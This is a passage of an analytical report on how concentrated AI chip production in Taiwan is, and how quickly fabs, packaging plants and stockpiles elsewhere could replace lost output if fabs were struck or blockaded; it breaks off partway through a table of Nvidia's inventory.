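# Strikes on chip fabrication plants as a deterrent, and the substitute capacity that blunts them

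## How AI chips are made and where the plants are

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. A few fabs, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those fabs belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. Because production is so concentrated, strategists have proposed threatening or even destroying the plants to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or to hold back a rival's AI programme.

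Whether a threat to a handful of factories could change what a state does about AI or Taiwan depends in good part on how quickly other plants could replace the lost production. If they could do so within a few months, the threat amounts to an expensive nuisance. If nothing could replace it for years, a government might well take the threat into account, though it might still go ahead for reasons unrelated to chips.

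### Four threats with different purposes

Discussions of the subject often run together four threats, which differ in who makes them and whose decision they are supposed to change:

- Taiwan, or the United States, threatens Taiwan's own fabs to deter an invasion. China would then win an island without its most valuable industry. (The better-known "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for those chips protects Taiwan from attack.)
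- China threatens the same fabs to slow American AI, which runs largely on chips from Taiwan.
- An outside power, most plausibly the United States, threatens fabs in China to slow Chinese AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, belongs partly here.
- A hostile state attacks fabs on American soil, such as TSMC's plant in Arizona.

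Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay from early 2026, explains why China might attack Taiwan's fabs. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, the essay argues, China's best strategy would change to "taking TSMC off of the board", which it could do with missiles, without an invasion. It proposes keeping China dependent on TSMC by selling it Nvidia's chips and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies place orders with TSMC, so that China would also lose something if the fabs were attacked.

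Beijing may be moving the other way. Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at overseas foundries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026. If China bought nothing from TSMC, it would lose less if TSMC's fabs were destroyed. An American or Taiwanese threat to destroy them would then deter China less, and China's own threat to destroy them would be more credible.

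Attacking TSMC's Arizona plant would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power to stop perhaps a tenth of the company's advanced wafer production. Attacking fabs in China would carry the same kind of risk and leave the much larger Taiwanese supply untouched. New AI chips could also be tracked as they leave the factories, which is practical only because there are so few factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China do this. The draft agreement lists disrupting a forbidden AI project as a last resort, but it is a plan for verification, not for attacking fabs.

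Deterrence means persuading someone not to act, and in 1959 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes an act unlikely to achieve its aim, while deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens harm in return. Wrecking Taiwan's fabs could in principle do either. It would deny Beijing its aim if Beijing wanted the island for its chip industry, but would only punish Beijing if it had other reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations holds that Beijing's interest in unification exists whatever economic benefit the island might bring, and on that view wrecking the fabs would do little to deter by denial. A preventive strike, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, is neither kind of deterrence because the attacker is no longer trying to persuade the rival.

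### One chip, from design to server

Nvidia's Blackwell is a convenient chip to follow because it has been the main product of the largest AI chip company and TSMC now makes some of it outside Taiwan.

The first step is design, which is done mostly by American companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google. A finished design is a set of files, which a company can copy and keep in several countries. New companies keep entering chip design without building factories of their own. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that OpenAI also turned to TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip, designed with Broadcom.

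The files then go to a fab. Over roughly three months, machines build up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and the finished wafer is cut into separate pieces called dies. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns too small for older equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and in recent years it has sold about 40 to 50 a year. ASML's place in the chain is unusual because fabs would keep printing with the machines they already have if it stopped shipping tomorrow. Its monopoly limits how fast anyone can build or rebuild a fab, but has much less effect on current output.

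TSMC's advanced fabs stand in a few science parks in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that more than 90% of the company's total capacity, including older kinds of chip, is on the island. The most recent estimate for advanced wafers comes from Handel Jones, head of the market research firm International Business Strategies. 三立新聞網's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report from this month, gives his figures as 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan and about 30,000 in Arizona. Jones puts Arizona at 10% to 12% of TSMC's global supply. That range matches Arizona's output divided by Taiwan's, but Arizona's share of their combined output is 9% to 11%.

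The American government counts 12 planned fabs and packaging plants in Arizona, but only the first fab is making chips, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Since late 2024 it has produced chips in volume on N4, a process node (generation of chipmaking technology) in the 4-nanometre class. Smaller numbers mean newer generations. The City of Phoenix says the fab's yields, the proportion of chips that are usable, are comparable to those in Taiwan.

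The age of the Arizona fabs' technology matters more. Taiwan already makes chips at 3 and 2 nanometres, about two generations ahead of Arizona by Jones's count, and its rules require overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind. The lag doesn't matter for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a 4-nanometre process, but the newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process that no Arizona fab runs yet. As buyers move to Rubin, Arizona will be able to make a smaller share of the newest AI chips, even if it produces the same number of wafers.

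An AI chip spends much of its time fetching data, so its processor needs memory close by. It uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of thin memory dies stacked beside the processor. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, a Blackwell chip has two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company that does much of its HBM work in Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix alone sold more than half of the world's supply in 2025 by most market counts. Memory is therefore the one major stage centred outside Taiwan, although South Korea is close to any war in the region and part of Micron's supply would be in the war zone.

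Advanced packaging joins processor dies to memory stacks. TSMC's main version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), sets them side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, so that they behave almost like one large chip. Without this step, a Blackwell's dies and memory cannot work together. TSMC does almost all advanced packaging, according to a New York Times report summarised in CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), and I-Connect007 found late in 2025 that all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, puts Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity at about 60%.

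In the last step, packaged chips are mounted on circuit boards and built into servers. This work is more geographically spread out than the earlier steps. Foxconn has built a plant for Blackwell servers in Houston, and Wistron has set up an assembly line in Dallas, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). Both companies are Taiwanese, and their Texas operations still need parts from suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan. Most of these partners make products that few people would consider strategic.

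China has its own supply chain, which is smaller and uses older technology. Huawei designs the Ascend family of AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, makes the dies at a few sites in the country. American export controls have blocked TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's biggest technology companies. ASML cannot sell EUV machines to Chinese fabs, so SMIC uses older lithography and prints the finest layers in several passes. Hart places SMIC's best stable process, usually classed at 7 nanometres, one to two generations behind TSMC. That is about right for the 4- and 3-nanometre chips that AI companies now buy, but the gap with TSMC's newest process is wider, because TSMC has introduced 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes since its own 7-nanometre one.

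Chinese memory makers are trying to replace the Korean HBM that American rules have kept from China since the end of 2024. By most accounts, memory limited Huawei more than wafers did in 2025. Reliable figures for the output of China's whole domestic supply chain are scarce. China also has a source of chips abroad, since Washington moved early in 2026 to let Nvidia sell it the H200, an older AI chip that TSMC makes. Losing Taiwan's fabs would therefore harm Chinese AI somewhat, while American AI would be almost unaffected by the loss of SMIC's.

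### The scarcest stage sets the output

Every finished chip has to pass through all of these stages, so output cannot exceed the capacity of the most restricted stage. Anyone assessing dependence on Taiwan should therefore use the smallest surviving share at any stage. Averaging the shares would overestimate surviving output, and multiplying them would underestimate it.

Suppose that before a war, the world finished 1,000 Blackwell-type chips in some short period, with every stage of production at its limit. The war then leaves 15% of wafer capacity, 5% of packaging capacity and all memory capacity. These numbers are invented for illustration.

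| Stage | Needed for 1,000 chips | Share that survives | Chips the remainder could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 2,000 processor dies | 15% | 150 |
| Memory | 8,000 HBM stacks | 100% | 1,000 |
| Packaging | 1,000 packaging slots | 5% | 50 |

Surviving output, the share of finished chip production that continues, is min(0.15, 1.00, 0.05) = 0.05, so the world finishes 50 chips. Its fabs still make 300 dies, but the packaging lines can use only 100, and the other 200 go into storage along with most of the memory. Doubling the surviving packaging capacity to 10% would double output, while raising wafer capacity from 15% to 30% would only add more unused dies.

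The smallest surviving percentage gives the surviving output only if every stage was running at full capacity before the war. A stage that had spare capacity can produce more than its surviving percentage suggests. If the packaging lines could handle 1,250 chips before the war but wafer supply limited production to 1,000, then 5% of the packaging lines could finish about 62 chips, a little over 6% of prewar output. The general method is to convert each stage's remaining capacity into finished chips, take the smallest number, and divide it by prewar world output.

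The supply chain currently has little such spare capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that customers had called silicon from TSMC the bottleneck, ahead of electric power, according to Stratechery. Once the stocks between stages ran out, a loss of wafers or packaging would therefore cut the output of finished chips by almost as much.

The rule also applies to less publicized stages. A server cannot ship if it lacks one power component or one cable. A single Nvidia platform relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, so it is quite possible that an obscure part would be the scarcest. Such parts are usually easier to find elsewhere than advanced packaging, so a reasonable first estimate can leave them out, with the warning that it may be too optimistic.

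### Two common errors

Figures for advanced chips cover more than AI chips, but they are often quoted as if they covered AI chips alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips and called this the biggest single point of failure in the world economy. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, which appears to reprint a New York Times investigation, describes the number as slightly above industry estimates. The category suited Bessent's warning about the whole economy, but it includes the processors in phones and laptops, so the figure can't be used to work out how many AI chips would be lost.

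Estimates of a plant's share of chip production can differ severalfold just because they count different categories of chips. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* estimates that TSMC's Arizona fab can make up to 24,000 wafers a month, not far below Jones's 30,000. Yet it puts the fab's share of the advanced wafer output projected for 2026 at 2.3%, while Jones's figure is 10% to 12%. The percentages differ mainly because they are shares of different totals. Heritage's percentage implies about 1.04 million advanced wafers a month worldwide, three to four times the TSMC output that Jones counts, and neither total is specific to AI chips.

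Much of the Arizona fab's output is not for AI. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, GeekRadar reports, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches. If one wafer yields 500 to 600 chips the size of a phone processor, that order takes about 14,000 to 17,000 wafers a month, or roughly half of the fab's output. Apple probably needs fewer wafers than that, because watch chips are small, but its order still takes up a large part of the output.

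Taiwan's share of advanced chip production can overstate or understate how much AI chip production would be lost if its fabs stopped, depending on who gets the wafers still made elsewhere. Suppose the world makes 300,000 advanced wafers a month, 75,000 of them for AI chips, and Taiwan makes 90% of the total. If Taiwan's fabs stopped and the plants abroad, which make the other 30,000, went on making phone chips, the loss of AI wafers would be 100%. If a government ordered those plants to make only AI chips, and they were able to, they would supply 30,000 of the 75,000 and the loss would be 60%.

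Wafers made abroad are still exposed to a war over Taiwan if their dies go back there for packaging, and counting them as safe is the other common error. TSMC is spending heavily to change this arrangement, so it is worth checking whether it still holds. In July 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported that crucial packaging steps for Blackwell remained offshore. Later that month TSMC made some of the first GB300 processors, a newer Blackwell model, in Arizona, and Saleem, relaying Taiwan's Commercial Times, wrote that they had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. In December, the New York Times report summarised by 三立新聞網 described chips from Arizona still travelling to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has only started early construction work on its first packaging plant in Arizona, according to GeekRadar.

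As of early December 2026, the loss of Taiwan would leave roughly a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers and almost none of its CoWoS packaging. Because the scarcest stage limits output, almost none of the chips that need CoWoS would be left either. Some chips that can run AI don't need it, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, according to I-Connect007. Cards of that kind can do useful AI work, but they are a poor substitute in the large clusters that train leading models.

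A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could have the same result without destroying anything. If it stopped cargo, dies made in Arizona could not reach the island for packaging, and the Phoenix fab could run at full capacity without adding a single Blackwell to the world's supply. According to the same New York Times report, diversifying supply beyond Taiwan would matter most in a blockade, which is true for wafers but not for chips that have to be packaged on the island.

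## How long lost production takes to replace

When a war stops a fab, its customers need another plant that can make the same chips or something close enough. How soon that plant can take over depends on how far its technology lags behind the stopped fab's, how much capacity it can free, how long customers take to redesign their chips and approve the results, and how soon new buildings, machines and trained staff are ready. A plant caught in the same war may be unable to take over, even if it is otherwise suitable.

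### Which delays overlap

Adding these delays together overestimates the distance, because some of the work can go on at the same time. Engineers can redesign a chip while builders put up the fab that will make it. Ramp-up, the period in which a new line climbs to full output and acceptable yields, has to wait for the machines. For a new fab:

distance = the longer of (redesign) and (construction and tool installation) + ramp-up

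In April 2026 TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, according to the trade site SemiWiki. The midpoints are 30 months and 18 months. Assuming the redesign takes 18 months, it would finish before the fab is built and add no delay, so replacement would take 30 + 18 = 48 months, rather than the 66 months given by adding all three delays.

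An existing plant with free capacity needs no construction. Replacement takes the time for a redesign plus one production run of about three months, or 21 months in total on the same assumption. If the plant already makes the chip for that customer, it needs only the production run. Replacing a lost wafer can therefore take three months, 21 months or four years, depending on whether the substitute plant already makes the chip, needs it redesigned, or has yet to be built.

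### What sets each delay

A foundry that doesn't have the right process needs the most time to replace lost production. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new technology such as A14, the generation after 2 nanometres, then building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. TSMC leads the industry, and a follower could well be slower. Buyers can shorten the wait by accepting an older chip. A company that couldn't get Rubin chips would still take Blackwells, so a 4-nanometre line is a partial substitute for a 3-nanometre one.

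Spare capacity would help most in the first year, but supply was still tight in June (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described how TSMC gets more from its existing plants by sharing work among the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines and converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips, but those conversions are in Tainan and would be lost too. With every line full, the quickest extra capacity for AI would come from displacing phone chips, by government order or because AI companies outbid Apple.

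Redesigning a chip for another foundry takes long because its physical layout is specific to one foundry's process. The customer has to redo the layout with different design rules and ready-made circuit blocks, make new masks (the patterned plates that lithography machines print from), wait for the first wafers and test them. A reasonable estimate is 12 to 24 months, plus several more if the first samples have a fault. TSMC's customers now start working with it at least two to three years in advance, according to the text of an earnings call on SemiWiki. Moving between two TSMC fabs that run the same process is far easier, but according to GeekRadar, each customer still has to qualify its own designs on the new line.

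The supply of new EUV machines could become the limit if the world tried to replace all the lost production at once. Suppose each advanced wafer needs 20 passes through an EUV machine and each machine can do 2,000 passes a day. Replacing Taiwan's 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month would then take about 90 machines. ASML makes 40 to 50 a year, so it could supply them in about two years if Samsung, Intel and the memory makers got none. Replacing only the wafers for AI chips, assumed to be 75,000 a month as in the previous section's example, would take about 25 machines, or roughly half a year of ASML's output. Real fabs probably need more machines than these assumed pass counts and daily rates imply.

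Skilled workers are harder to obtain than machines. In 2023 TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab, blaming a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment, although it later made up some of the delay. The City of Phoenix puts TSMC's staff in Arizona at more than 3,500. Most of the company's process engineers are in Taiwan, and Wei told investors in April that TSMC ramps its newest node there because production has to work closely with research and development. An Arizona fab cut off from Taiwan could keep running a process its staff already know, but it would have much more trouble bringing up a new one unless many of those engineers got out.

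A substitute fab's distance from the war is a separate factor. South Korea and Japan are close to Taiwan and host American forces, so their fabs can replace lost production only if the fighting stays away from them and cargo keeps moving. Fabs in Arizona are far from the fighting but buy parts, chemicals and expertise from Taiwan.

### TSMC in Arizona and Japan

TSMC's official investment in Arizona is $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). When the company broke ground on its fifth fab there on 4 December 2026, Wei announced an additional $100 billion, and President Trump, who was at the ceremony, said this took the total to $365 billion. TSMC clarified the same day that it had already announced the $100 billion in July. A White House official still gave Reuters the higher total, and some coverage, including Deutscher's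 *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026), treated the money as new. TSMC's figure is the one to use because it matches the U.S. Department of Commerce's July press release, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), in which the $100 billion pays for four of the 12 planned facilities.

The investment total says little about when chips will arrive. Wei told analysts in July that the schedule for the new money would depend on the market. The dates for individual plants are more useful:

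| Arizona plant | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab, 4 nm | Running, about 30,000 wafers a month | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab, 3 nm | Built, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab, 2 nm and A16 | Ground broken in April 2025 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Early construction by April 2026 | No public date |
| Fifth fab | Ground broken in December 2026 | No public date |
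| First packaging plant | Early construction by April 2026 | No public date |

The date for the second fab, slightly earlier than the previous target, comes from 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October earnings call. The third fab's start comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*. The information on the fourth fab and the packaging plant comes from Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), which adds that construction was already set to run past 2030 under the plan as it stood in April, before the extra $100 billion.

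These dates fit Wei's rule fairly well. TSMC says it chose Phoenix in 2020, so the first fab took about four years from decision to volume production. The third will have taken nearly five years from groundbreaking if it starts production at the end of the decade. By the same rule, the fifth fab would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. It would still be under construction in 2027 or 2028, so it would offer no protection against a war in those years.

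TSMC can build faster in Taiwan. In October it announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). That is only 15 to 20 months from announcement to volume production, probably because the site, suppliers and trained staff were already there. An emergency programme might match that pace under very good conditions, but those conditions exist mainly in Taiwan.

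The second fab matters most for the next few years because it could make Rubin's dies in Arizona at about the time Rubin and its successors make up most of the market. TSMC has not said how many wafers the fab will produce. If it matches the first fab, Arizona would reach about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2028 or 2029. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to hold around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once all the announced fabs are finished.

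Taiwan's capacity is also growing, probably faster for now. TSMC plans 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, according to 华尔街见闻, and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. Arizona's output could therefore double without covering a larger share of a Taiwanese loss than it does today.

TSMC already makes older kinds of chip at Kumamoto, on Kyushu in southern Japan. It now plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second fab there and expects volume production in 2028, so the fab will contribute nothing to AI before then. TSMC's customers already know the process, so they would need to make only small changes to their designs. However, the fab would be close to a war over Taiwan, and its wafers would have to be packaged elsewhere.

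TSMC was also considering production in Texas and cooperation with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei said that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* describes Terafab as a plan of Tesla and Intel. Nothing has been decided, so any estimate of substitute capacity for the next four years should exclude these plans.

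### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung is TSMC's closest rival on paper. It began making 3-nanometre chips in 2022 and 2-nanometre chips late in 2025. It also makes its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and does its own advanced packaging, so it could in principle do every step of making an AI chip. Its weaknesses have been yield and scale. The market research firm TrendForce estimated that Samsung had about 7% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025 and TSMC about 70%. Most of Samsung's advanced capacity is in South Korea, where a wider war could reach it.

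In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, which was then planned to start production in 2026. Korean press reports put the first phase at roughly 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month. Tesla's chips are designed for Samsung's process, so Tesla would lose little time if strikes shut down fabs elsewhere. Nvidia would have to redesign its chips for that process and would probably wait 18 months or more for useful quantities. By then, Tesla's orders might fill Taylor's capacity.

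Intel has the most advanced American fab outside TSMC's campus, and Wei calls the company a formidable competitor in Wccftech's *TSMC’s CEO Calls Intel a Formidable Competitor*. Intel started volume production on its 18A process, which it compares with TSMC's 2-nanometre process, in Arizona late in 2025. Trade press reports put the fab's eventual capacity at around 40,000 wafers a month, but Intel fills the line mainly with its own processors and has said that yields would not reach normal industry levels until about 2027. Few outside customers have designs ready for 18A, so an AI company that turned to Intel only after losing production in Taiwan would again need one to two years to redesign its chips.

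Intel's packaging may help replace lost production more than its wafers would. Its method, EMIB, joins dies through small silicon bridges and can do much of what CoWoS does. Intel could package TSMC's Arizona wafers at its plants in New Mexico and Malaysia, but engineers would first have to redesign the package and sometimes the edges of the dies. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another plant near Phoenix and plans to start production early in 2028. Because packaging is the stage with almost no surviving capacity, a modest line at either company could raise world output more than a new fab would.

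Rapidus, a company that the Japanese government set up with large industrial firms, is the furthest from volume production. It made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in Hokkaido in July 2025, using technology licensed from IBM, and aims to reach volume production in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. It plans to make about 6,000 wafers a month at first and about 25,000 a month roughly a year later. It has never sold an advanced chip and is likely to miss these dates, so it is safer to assume that it will contribute almost nothing before 2029 or 2030.

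### If China lost SMIC's advanced lines

The same method gives a different answer for China, because a substitute would only have to match SMIC's 7-nanometre class, which older lithography machines can make. China has many fabs that use these machines to make less advanced chips. Converting some of them would take time, mostly to tune the process and improve yield, but wouldn't require EUV machines or a new building.

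China has also been building substitute capacity for reasons other than the threat of strikes. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI processors would start production around the end of that year and two more in 2026. It said the three together could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines were producing at the time. Chip designs made for SMIC would need some rework before those fabs could use them. China could recover a good part of its AI wafer production within a year of losing SMIC's lines if the new fabs are running as planned, but how well they are running is not publicly known.

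The immediate loss is even smaller where memory is scarcer than dies. In a hypothetical example, Chinese fabs can make dies for 100 AI chips in some period, 60 of them at SMIC, but the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production to 65 chips. Losing SMIC leaves dies for 40 chips, so output falls from 65 to 40, a loss of 38%, although die production falls by 60%.

China would struggle to rebuild its advanced production lines. They use the better immersion lithography machines, which Dutch rules now require a licence to export, and Chinese-made replacements are still immature. SMIC could take machines from its less advanced fabs or use any spares Chinese companies have stockpiled, but after that, new capacity would depend on domestic toolmakers. Buying Nvidia's H200 chips wouldn't make up for the lost production either, because the United States would be very unlikely to keep selling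 AI chips to a country whose fabs it had just attacked.

Whoever attacked SMIC could also reach all of these Chinese substitutes. If the attacker hit only SMIC's lines, a return to half of previous output within 12 months seems plausible. If it also hit the other advanced fabs, two to four years is a better guess. Both figures are judgements, and the range is wide mainly because little is known about the output of Huawei's fabs.

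### How quickly damaged fabs have recovered

Fabs have recovered from accidents and natural disasters much faster than anyone could build new ones. Most of the losses in the table are the companies' own figures, and the entry for 1999 is approximate.

| Event | Output lost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | One to two weeks of production in Hsinchu | About two weeks for most lines |
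| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Some unfinished wafers; about NT$3 billion for TSMC | Over 70% of tools in 10 hours, all within 3 days |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Tens of thousands of wafers by outside estimates; NT$5.3 billion for TSMC | A few days |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | About 71,000 wafers at Samsung's Austin fab | About six weeks |
| Renesas fire, Japan, March 2021 | About ¥17 billion of sales for each month of full stoppage | 29 days to restart, 97 to full capacity |

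TSMC recovered much faster from an earthquake in 2024 than in 1999 because it now designs its fabs for earthquakes and has practised restarting them. It lost three days to the magnitude 7 earthquake in 2024. Restarting a fab that has stopped without warning is usually slow, even when almost everything in it still works. Samsung needed about six weeks to recover from the Texas freeze, although the storm did little lasting damage to the building. NXP, another chipmaker in Austin, lost about a month of production to the same storm.

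The fire at Renesas, which makes chips for cars, is the closest precedent for losing part of a fab. It burned about 600 square metres on one floor and damaged some 23 machines. Toolmakers rushed replacements to the plant and carmakers sent their own people to help, but the plant still took more than three months to return to full capacity. A large advanced fab has thousands of machines, many of which take a year or longer to deliver.

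All five are best cases. The buildings stood and most of the machines survived. The staff came back to work. Power returned, the ports stayed open, and suppliers elsewhere could concentrate on one customer in trouble. A war over Taiwan could remove several of these conditions together, and engineers from ASML and other foreign suppliers would probably leave the island and stay away. The disaster record therefore gives a minimum for light damage in a short crisis. If the fabs were intact and only a blockade had stopped them, weeks or a few months would be a fair estimate once the blockade ended. (Bombed factories have sometimes recovered surprisingly fast as well, a record taken up later.)

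### What replacing Taiwan would cost

The most widely circulated estimate is still one from 2021, when the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. The estimate covers all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking at the volumes of that time, including many older types of chips, and assumes the builders could get tools and qualified people. It predates the AI boom and the large growth in advanced packaging.

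TSMC's Arizona plans allow a rough update. If $265 billion buys about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond, replacing the other 70% at the same price would cost 265 × 70 / 30, or about $620 billion. TSMC gave the same 30% for its earlier $165 billion plan, which would put the cost at about $385 billion. A range of $400 billion to $600 billion seems about right for the newest processes alone. That range leaves out TSMC's large 3- and 5-nanometre capacity in Taiwan, but it includes some packaging and research and reflects the high cost of building in Arizona.

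Sums like these are large but affordable. TSMC alone plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capital investment in 2026, so the 2021 estimate is less than six years of one company's current budget. In an emergency, governments and AI companies would pay, but money could not eliminate the four years that a new fab needs or supply an experienced workforce. More pessimistic guesses from around 2022 were trillions of dollars and 10 to 15 years, because they assumed that Taiwan's engineers would be lost along with its fabs. Those guesses are probably too high for AI chips, which need only part of the lost capacity and would get priority in any rationing.

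David Feith, a former official of the US National Security Council, rejects the rumour that America could do without Taiwan within 18 months and expects it to rely heavily on the island for many years, according to Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*. Feith also names factory permits and labour restrictions as obstacles to building in the United States. A government in an emergency could relax both fairly quickly, but training workers would take just as long.

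### Three replacement curves

The curves below show how world output of advanced AI chips that need HBM would recover if Taiwan lost all its fabs and packaging plants in December 2026 and recovered none of them within four years. Output is the number of finished chips made, as a share of the level just before the loss, and excludes stocks. Older chips count the same as newer ones, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would be.

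The middle case starts from 75,000 AI wafers a month before the loss.

| Months after the loss | AI wafers a month outside Taiwan | Wafer share | Packaging share | Output restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,000 | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| 12 | 20,000 | 27% | 10% | 10% |
| 24 | 30,000 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 48 | 52,000 | 69% | 80% | 69% |

Arizona's current output of 30,000 wafers a month and the start of its second fab in 2027 are sourced, and the other figures are assumptions. A third of Arizona's wafers go to AI after six months and two-thirds from the first year on. The second fab, delayed by the war, contributes 8,000 wafers a month after two years, and Arizona as a whole reaches 60,000 a month after four. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Japanese fab together add 5,000 AI wafers a month after two years and 12,000 after four. The packaging shares are the weakest estimates, because they depend on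 Intel and Amkor taking on redesigned packages during the first two years and on new plants then opening in the United States and Asia.

Packaging limits output for at least the first two years in this case. Packaging lines can be installed faster than fabs can be built, especially in a building that already has clean rooms, so wafer production should become the limit once the first emergency lines are working.

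The low and high cases change the assumptions about people, packaging and the spread of the war:

| Case | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Middle | 3% | 10% | 30% | about 70% |
| High | 8% | 25% | 60% | 100% |

In the low case, the war cuts off South Korea and Japan, Arizona runs short of Taiwanese parts and specialists, and almost all packaging has to wait for new plants. In the high case, South Korea and Japan stay out of the fighting, many Taiwanese engineers reach Arizona, Washington allocates nearly every advanced wafer made in the United States to AI chips, and Intel's packaging lines take over within months. Even then, three-quarters of output is still missing after a year. The low case deserves more weight than its position at the edge of the range suggests, because it requires only a wider war, while the high case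 requires everything to go well at once.

The percentages are relative to production before the loss, but without a war production would have kept growing. If world output would have doubled every two years, production in the middle case would be 15% of the no-war level after 24 months and about 17% after 48.

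## What stockpiles and installed chips can cover

If Taiwan's fabs stopped production, AI companies would still receive chips for a while from warehouses and from factories already building them into servers. Their installed compute, meaning the AI chips already in data centres, would keep running. Losing the fabs would eventually stop computing power from growing, so a threat to fabs mainly threatens how large an AI programme can become. How soon growth stops depends on how many finished chips are waiting to go into service.

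### Counting stocks in months

Stocks at different stages are easiest to compare in months of normal output. One month here means the number of finished AI chips the world made in the last month before the loss.

The largest stock is inside the fabs. A wafer spends about three months in production, so a fab that runs steadily contains about three months' worth of unfinished wafers. An attack that destroys the fab also destroys these wafers, and a long power cut can ruin many of them. Later stages of the supply chain hold finished dies, HBM, packaged chips, servers in assembly and servers waiting for electricity.

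Simply adding these stocks together can count one chip twice, since dies and memory go into the same chip. The scarcest part sets the limit, as it does for output:

chips from stock = packaged chips not yet running + the smallest of (chips the dies can supply), (chips the memory can supply) and (chips the surviving packaging lines can finish)

The same mistake can happen with forecasts. Huawei's projected output for 2025 and 2026 included dies it already had in stock, according to a press report on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, so adding the stock to the projection would count those dies twice. All the counts should also be for the same day, because a chip in Nvidia's warehouse in July could be in a cloud company's unopened server in September and be counted again.

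### What Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies hold

Nvidia publishes the most useful figures. For the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $31.6 billion of inventory, and $24.1 billion as the cost of what it had sold. The inventory was therefore worth about 3.9 months of sales at cost. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) broke the total down by stage:

| Stage | January 2026 | July 2026 | Months of sales, July |
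|---|---|---|---|
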